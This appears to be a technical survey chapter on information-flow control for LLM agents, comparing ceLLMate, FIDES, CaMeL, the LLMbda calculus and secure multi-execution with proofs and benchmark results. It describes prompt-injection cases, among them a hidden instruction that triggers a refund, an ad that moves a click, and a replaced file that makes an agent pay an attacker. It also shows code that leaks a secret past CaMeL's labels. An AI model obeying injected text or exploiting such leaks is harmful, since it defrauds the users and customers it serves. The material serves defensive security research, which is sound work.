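Suppose a policy lets Bob's agent issue refunds of up to $50. A customer hides an instruction in her message, and the agent refunds $45 for an undamaged bowl. A check on the web request would let the refund through because the site and button are right and the amount is within the limit. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that ceLLMate doesn't track whether untrusted data caused a request.

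Fixed permissions don't block every attack that manipulates the interface. If the policy allows voting on a forum, an advertisement that moves the agent's click to the wrong post still produces a permitted vote. The ceLLMate paper overstates the protection when it argues that fixed permissions block all such attacks because the system doesn't use the screen to interpret actions.

Access control requires only that the policy permit every action, whereas noninterference requires that untrusted content not change the actions. The policy permits the fraudulent refund, but the refund violates noninterference because untrusted content led the agent to issue it. An agent that misreads Bob's own instruction and deletes a product may break the access control policy without violating noninterference. Generation integrity relaxes noninterference by letting untrusted content influence an action, but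 only in ways fixed in advance.

A policy could combine the two by requiring a trusted choice for refunds and accepting an untrusted one for upvotes. To enforce this at the web request, the agent's software would have to pass along the label of the click that caused it. ceLLMate receives no such label, so it would treat the $45 refund the same way whether Bob or the customer had chosen it.

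## Has noninterference been proved for any agent?

Even if the software that checks Bob's web requests received a label with each click, its check would be only as reliable as the label. Tests can show that labels were right for particular inputs, but noninterference must hold for all inputs, so it needs a proof.

*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) proves a form of noninterference for agents that work with text. The computer-checked proof covers every program in the LLMbda calculus, the paper's small formal language for agents.

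### What a proof has to handle

A model's outputs are random, so the proof has to compare the probabilities of outcomes. Wu and colleagues' guarantee has this form, but it covers only the agent's steps in one fixed design.

Many agents also write code as they run, and nobody can inspect that code in advance. A proof of noninterference therefore has to hold for any code the model might write, including code it writes after reading an attacker's text.

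Some runs never finish, because the program loops forever or a policy check stops it. If a secret affects whether a run finishes, anyone waiting for the output learns something about the secret. Most information-flow systems allow this leak because preventing it would be very restrictive. They are designed for termination-insensitive noninterference, which lets secrets affect whether a run finishes but nothing else that outsiders see.

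Randomness makes this property surprisingly hard to define. Suppose an agent picks greeting A or B with equal probability and posts it publicly. If a customer's private record shows a debt, the agent gets stuck whenever it has picked B:

| Customer's record | Posts A | Posts B | Never finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debt | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Debt | 50% | 0% | 50% |

The secret affects only whether the run finishes, so a termination-insensitive definition should allow this program. An obvious definition, which compares only the runs that finish, would wrongly reject it, because greeting A appears in 50% of those runs when there is no debt and in 100% when there is one. Garby and colleagues tried that definition before finding one that works.

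Finally, useful agents need endorsements, which break strict noninterference on purpose. A theorem about such agents has to specify which protection remains.

### What FIDES guarantees

FIDES aims for a weaker property called explicit secrecy. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* defines it for a deterministic model. Let d₁ be the data that the agent's tools can read and write, and let g be the combined effect of the tool calls in one run. Let =_L mean "has the same public data". The condition is:

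for every d₂ with d₁ =_L d₂: g(d₁) =_L g(d₂)

Under this condition, the public results would be the same if the agent made the same calls with different secrets. The condition doesn't cover cases where different secrets lead to different calls.

Explicit secrecy misses a leak in Bob's refund task. It holds because the same refund call would give the same public result whether the message was about a cracked bowl or a late one. But the agent would have closed the case if the message had been about a late bowl. Noninterference would not hold, because the refund and the closed case are different public results.

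The FIDES team deliberately chose a property weaker than noninterference, arguing that noninterference would essentially forbid an agent from using any tool with public effects after a tool that may read secrets. They also leave out side channels such as timing and the length of network packets. The gap between the two properties mainly concerns secrets. For integrity, FIDES labels each tool call based on everything the planner has read, so a policy can refuse a call that untrusted text may have caused.

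The 2025 paper's definition is weaker than its name suggests. It treats the agent's conversation as part of the program, and only the tools' stored data as data. Once a tool has returned a secret to the planner, the secret's text becomes a constant inside g. If the planner then copies that text into a public post, the post is the same for every d₂, so the condition still holds. FIDES's label checks would block this post, so the system is stricter than the definition.

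### Two leaks in CaMeL

CaMeL does track implicit flows, but it has no comparable theorem. Garby and colleagues found two ways for a secret to escape its labels. One uses a program like this, in which the account balance is secret:

```
low = True
rich = True
if balance > threshold:
    low = False
if low:
    rich = False
if rich:
    send_email(outsider, "The customer is rich")
```

CaMeL raises a variable's label only when an assignment actually runs, which has these results:

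| Condition | Balance above the threshold | Balance at or below it |
|---|---|---|
| `balance > threshold` | `low` becomes False and secret | `low` stays True and public |
| `low` | `rich` stays True and public | `rich` becomes False and public |
| `rich` | the email goes out | no email |

In both runs `rich` keeps a public label, although its value reveals whether the balance is above the threshold. This is again the untaken-branch problem that Fenton described in 1974.

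A standard remedy is to stop the program when it tries to change a public variable inside a branch that depends on a secret. Here, the program would stop at `low = False`. An observer could still learn one bit from whether the program stopped. Termination-insensitive noninterference allows this leak.

CaMeL can also leak one bit each time it retries a failed program. Ordinary Python code outside the tracked interpreter starts each new attempt without labels, even though whether a policy blocked the last attempt can depend on a secret. If each attempt tests a different bit of the secret, repeated attempts could leak all of it. CaMeL removes some information from the error messages between attempts, but without a formal guarantee.

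These leaks show that CaMeL's labels can be wrong, but they don't give an outsider an easy way to attack. CaMeL's planner writes the program before any untrusted text arrives, so a customer's review couldn't make the planner write the code above. A third flaw seems more likely to matter in practice. When a program inserts an untrusted value into a longer string, CaMeL can treat the result as trusted. Planners often build strings this way, so one could remove a label by accident.

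### The LLMbda calculus

LLMbda is based on the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language built from functions. Every value has a label, and every operation passes labels on. The agent's conversation with its model also has a label, the join of the labels on everything the program has sent. When the model replies, the interpreter can run the reply as code, with the program-counter label set to the conversation's label. Code that the model writes after reading a stranger's review can therefore produce only untrusted results.

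CaMeL and FIDES build the division between planner and quarantined model into their designs. In LLMbda, a program can create it from two operations on conversations. If Bob's agent needs to know whether a review is abusive, the program can do the following:

1. `fork` starts a temporary copy of the conversation.
2. `clear` empties the copy, so the model won't see Bob's other business.
3. The program sends the review and the question. The copy's label becomes untrusted, and so does the answer.
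4. When the fork ends, the interpreter discards the copy and restores the original conversation, which is still trusted.

The program now has an untrusted answer that it can store or pass on. If it sends the answer to the planner's conversation, that conversation becomes untrusted too.

A conversation can also leak the way CaMeL's variable `rich` does. Suppose a program tells the model that x is false, sends "Set x = true" only if a secret is true, and then asks for x. If the secret is false, the program never sends the second message, so nothing would mark the conversation as secret. LLMbda prevents this leak by blocking messages from a secret branch to a public conversation.

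### The noninterference theorem

The theorem considers an observer who can see only data with labels up to some level m. If two runs differ at the start only in data hidden from this observer, the probabilities of what the observer sees at the end must be compatible, meaning that the probabilities could become equal if some runs finished more often.

Let C be a conversation and e a program together with its data. Let ∼ₘ mean "looks the same to observer m", and let ⟦pc ⊢ C, e⟧ₘ be the probabilities of the final results as m sees them. Garby and colleagues call the property TIPNI, for termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference:

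C₀ ∼ₘ C₁ and e₀ ∼ₘ e₁ ⟹ ⟦pc ⊢ C₀, e₀⟧ₘ ⌣ ⟦pc ⊢ C₁, e₁⟧ₘ

The symbol ⌣ stands for compatibility. Two sets of probabilities P₀ and P₁ are compatible if some ω satisfies:

P₀(x) ≤ ω(x) and P₁(x) ≤ ω(x) for every result x, with Σ ω(x) ≤ 1

The greeting program passes, because ω can give A and B a probability of 50% each. A program that always posted A for customers with a debt and B for the others would fail, because ω would have to give A and B a probability of 100% each, which adds up to 200%.

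The theorem also limits how much an observer can learn from one run. If n₀ and n₁ are the probabilities that the two runs never finish, then:

½ Σ |P₀(x) − P₁(x)| ≤ (n₀ + n₁)/2

For the greetings, both sides equal 0.25. If every run finishes, the right-hand side is zero and the observer sees exactly the same probabilities. But the limit applies to a single run. If Bob restarts his agent each time a policy stops it, his restarts may have the same effect as CaMeL's retry loop.

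To prove the theorem, Garby and colleagues imagine a second way of running each program, which skips any computation as soon as its label rises above the observer's level and substitutes an empty value. This version never uses the hidden data, so it gives the same probabilities, ω, for both starting points. Skipping can only remove chances to get stuck, so every visible result is at least as likely under ω as in the real run, which makes ω the common upper limit that compatibility requires.

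### Keeping secrets safe from endorsements

With endorsements, the integrity guarantee can no longer hold in full, but Garby and colleagues prove that secrets remain protected. They split each label into an integrity part and a confidentiality part, and show that TIPNI still holds for every observer who ignores the integrity part, whatever untrusted text the attacker supplies and whatever the program endorses. They call this version insulated TIPNI.

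For Bob, this means that a program may endorse an account number from an invoice, perhaps wrongly, but the endorsement can't change the "secret" label on a customer's address. For a program that declassifies secrets, the same theorem would instead protect integrity.

A chain of endorsements could still give a stranger a lot of influence. If a program endorses a stranger's text and then gives it to a model that writes code, the new code runs as trusted and can endorse more text. Garby and colleagues suggest marking each endorsed value and refusing to endorse it again. Their theorems still hold with this rule, but they haven't proved exactly how much protection it adds.

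If a plan contains no endorsements, the planner's code must satisfy the tools' policies even if an attacker completely controls the planner. This guarantee depends on the tools' developer labeling the sources correctly and checking the labels at every sink.

### An interpreter with a proof

A theorem about a language guarantees little about an agent if the software that runs the language has errors, as CaMeL's leaks demonstrate. Garby and colleagues therefore wrote LLMbda's interpreter in Lean, a language for both programs and computer-checked proofs, and proved that the interpreter's results have exactly the probabilities that the noninterference theorem describes. They believe no earlier program that calls a language model has had such a proof.

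The proof about the interpreter assumes that the model draws each reply from a fixed probability distribution that depends only on the conversation so far. The proof doesn't cover the code that contacts the model over the internet, or the Python layer that connected the interpreter to AgentDojo for the tests.

Their test agent, RANDORI, avoids CaMeL's retry leak by first testing a draft program on invented data, with harmless versions of the tools. The planner corrects its mistakes during this test, when no untrusted text can reach it. It then writes the final program, including any endorsements, before that program reads real data. If the final program fails, RANDORI doesn't try again.

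### Results on the banking tasks

Garby and colleagues ran AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks three times each. These are the shares that the agents completed without attacks:

| Agent | GPT-5.2 | MiMo-v2.5 | Qwen3.7-plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| RANDORI | 75.0% | 64.6% | 75.0% |
| RANDORI without endorsements | not tested | 54.2% | 62.5% |
| CaMeL without policy checks | 66.7% | 70.8% | not tested |
| CaMeL with policy checks | 37.5% | 37.5% | not tested |

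CaMeL completed just over half as many tasks with its policy checks on as with them off. Garby and colleagues point to a similar drop for TypeGuard, a defense written in Haskell, from 15 of 21 Slack tasks to 8.

The comparison favors RANDORI somewhat, because its policies are less strict than CaMeL's and its planner is allowed to endorse whatever it decides a task needs. The margins of error are also wide, since there were only 16 tasks. RANDORI with GPT-5.2 scored 75.0% ± 18.9, and CaMeL with its checks on scored 37.5% ± 26.6. An agent can therefore do useful work while a verified interpreter tracks its labels, but the results don't show that the proof makes the agent more useful.

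For the security tests, the researchers combined each task with nine attacks and ran each of the 144 combinations three times with each of three models, for 1,296 runs in all. Two attacks succeeded. In 97 of the combinations, the attack needed an action that no sensible plan for the task would contain, so only the other 47 combinations, or 423 runs, seriously tested the labels.

Both successful attacks happened when the user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The planner had decided in advance to endorse the payment details, so the agent paid the attacker in two of the three runs of this test with GPT-5.2. The theorem still held, because the endorsement was part of the program and no secret escaped. Without endorsements, RANDORI would have blocked this payment, but it also couldn't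 have paid a legitimate bill from a file.

CaMeL without policy checks failed on a task that required following a file's instructions precisely. Its planner twice wrote a loop that turned each instruction in the file into a tool call. This let the attacker choose the agent's actions, which CaMeL's design is supposed to prevent.

### What the theorems leave out

All these theorems take the labels as given, so they don't show whether the labels are correct. LLMbda treats a value without a label as trusted and public, so if a developer forgets to label a tool that reads web pages, the proof will apply to strangers' text as if Bob had written it.

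Nor can it detect a planner that misunderstands Bob, because noninterference only compares runs with the same instruction.

The proofs do not cover timing either. LLMbda's theorem compares final results, not how long they took. If the agent answers more slowly when a customer has a long history of complaints, an outsider who times the replies may learn something about that history even if the replies are otherwise identical.

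False data can also pass every check, as the replaced payment file did. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that labels acquired in a branch of their agent don't spread to the main agent, but they don't prove that the branch's answer is true.

Tests can check some of these assumptions in a running system. Alpay (2026) defines noninterference with permitted leakage as three games, which cover instructions, retrieved secrets and the agent's powers to act. The paper also turns these games into a benchmark. A successful attack in a game would reveal a real violation, but a failed attack wouldn't prove that none exists.

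### From pixels to clicks

None of these theorems covers the path from a screenshot's pixels to a click without either assuming a correct mask or treating the whole screenshot as untrusted. LLMbda handles text, and FIDES models messages and tool calls. Choudhary and colleagues' execution-integrity theorem covers clicks, but it assumes that all attacker-controlled content is labeled correctly and that the grounding model finds the right target.

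If the system labeled every screenshot untrusted and secret, the reasoning in LLMbda would apply, and noninterference would in principle be easy to prove without a mask. But this is the whole-frame label again, and it would inconvenience Bob in the same way. With any finer labeling, the guarantee depends on how the system divides each screenshot between labels.

### Running the agent once for each label

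Secure multi-execution doesn't need to track labels inside a program. Devriese and Piessens proposed it in 2010 in *Noninterference Through Secure Multi-Execution*. It runs the program once for each security level. Each copy receives only the inputs allowed at its level, with default values for the rest, and can produce outputs only at that level. A secret can't affect public outputs because the copy that produces them never receives it.

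This suits language models because the argument doesn't depend on how the program works inside. Bob's shop has four labels, so the system would run four copies. Only the copy limited to trusted, public data could choose a public action that requires a trusted decision.

That copy would do well at publishing the opening hours Bob dictated but would fail at the refund task, because it couldn't read the customer's message. Secure multi-execution preserves the behavior of programs that already satisfy noninterference, but it can't make a task satisfy it. The copies would also sample their outputs separately, so one might open the product form while another composed text for a different page.

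Siddiqui and colleagues tried part of this idea by running a model again on only the permitted documents. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 preprint by I. Adams that proposes the full technique for language models. Aun and colleagues apply the technique to an agent's tools.

They want to stop a tool with hidden malicious code from sending private data to a service it may legitimately contact. For example, a text-recognition tool might receive an invoice and a salary sheet, but its outside service may see only the invoice. The defense works as follows:

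1. A clean process loads the tool's code but never receives user data.
2. For each call, the system makes temporary copies of this process. One copy receives only the invoice and may contact the service. Another receives both documents and may return a result to the agent.
3. The system discards the copies after the call, so the tool can't save the salary sheet for later.

The system decides which copies to make based on the destinations the tool declared in advance. If it waited to see which services the tool contacted, the tool could leak one bit per call through its choice of services.

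Aun and colleagues prove that a service receives only requests based on data it may see. The proof assumes that the copies can't communicate, that the starting process holds no user data and that the labels are right, and it doesn't cover leaks through timing. They detected no unauthorized disclosure in 153 attack runs. Under other defenses and a reduced version of their own, they detected it in 5.9% to 74.5% of runs. Calls that needed one copy took 10 to 49 milliseconds. Running a large model several times would take much longer.

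Another approach, described in *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture* (2023), divides the training data into security domains and builds models from separate parts, so that each user's answers draw only on data that user may access. In tests with versions of the older language models GPT-2 and OPT, this added at most 1.9% to the running time when the parts ran in parallel. The method protects secrets in the training data but not those on the agent's screen.

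Secure multi-execution again needs a mask when the input is a screen. The trusted copy must receive a screenshot without the review and the advertisement, so the system must first identify which pixels to remove. Secure-CUA divides the screen between its two models in a similar way. The copies would also share one live application, so the system would have to keep masking whatever the untrusted copy typed into it.
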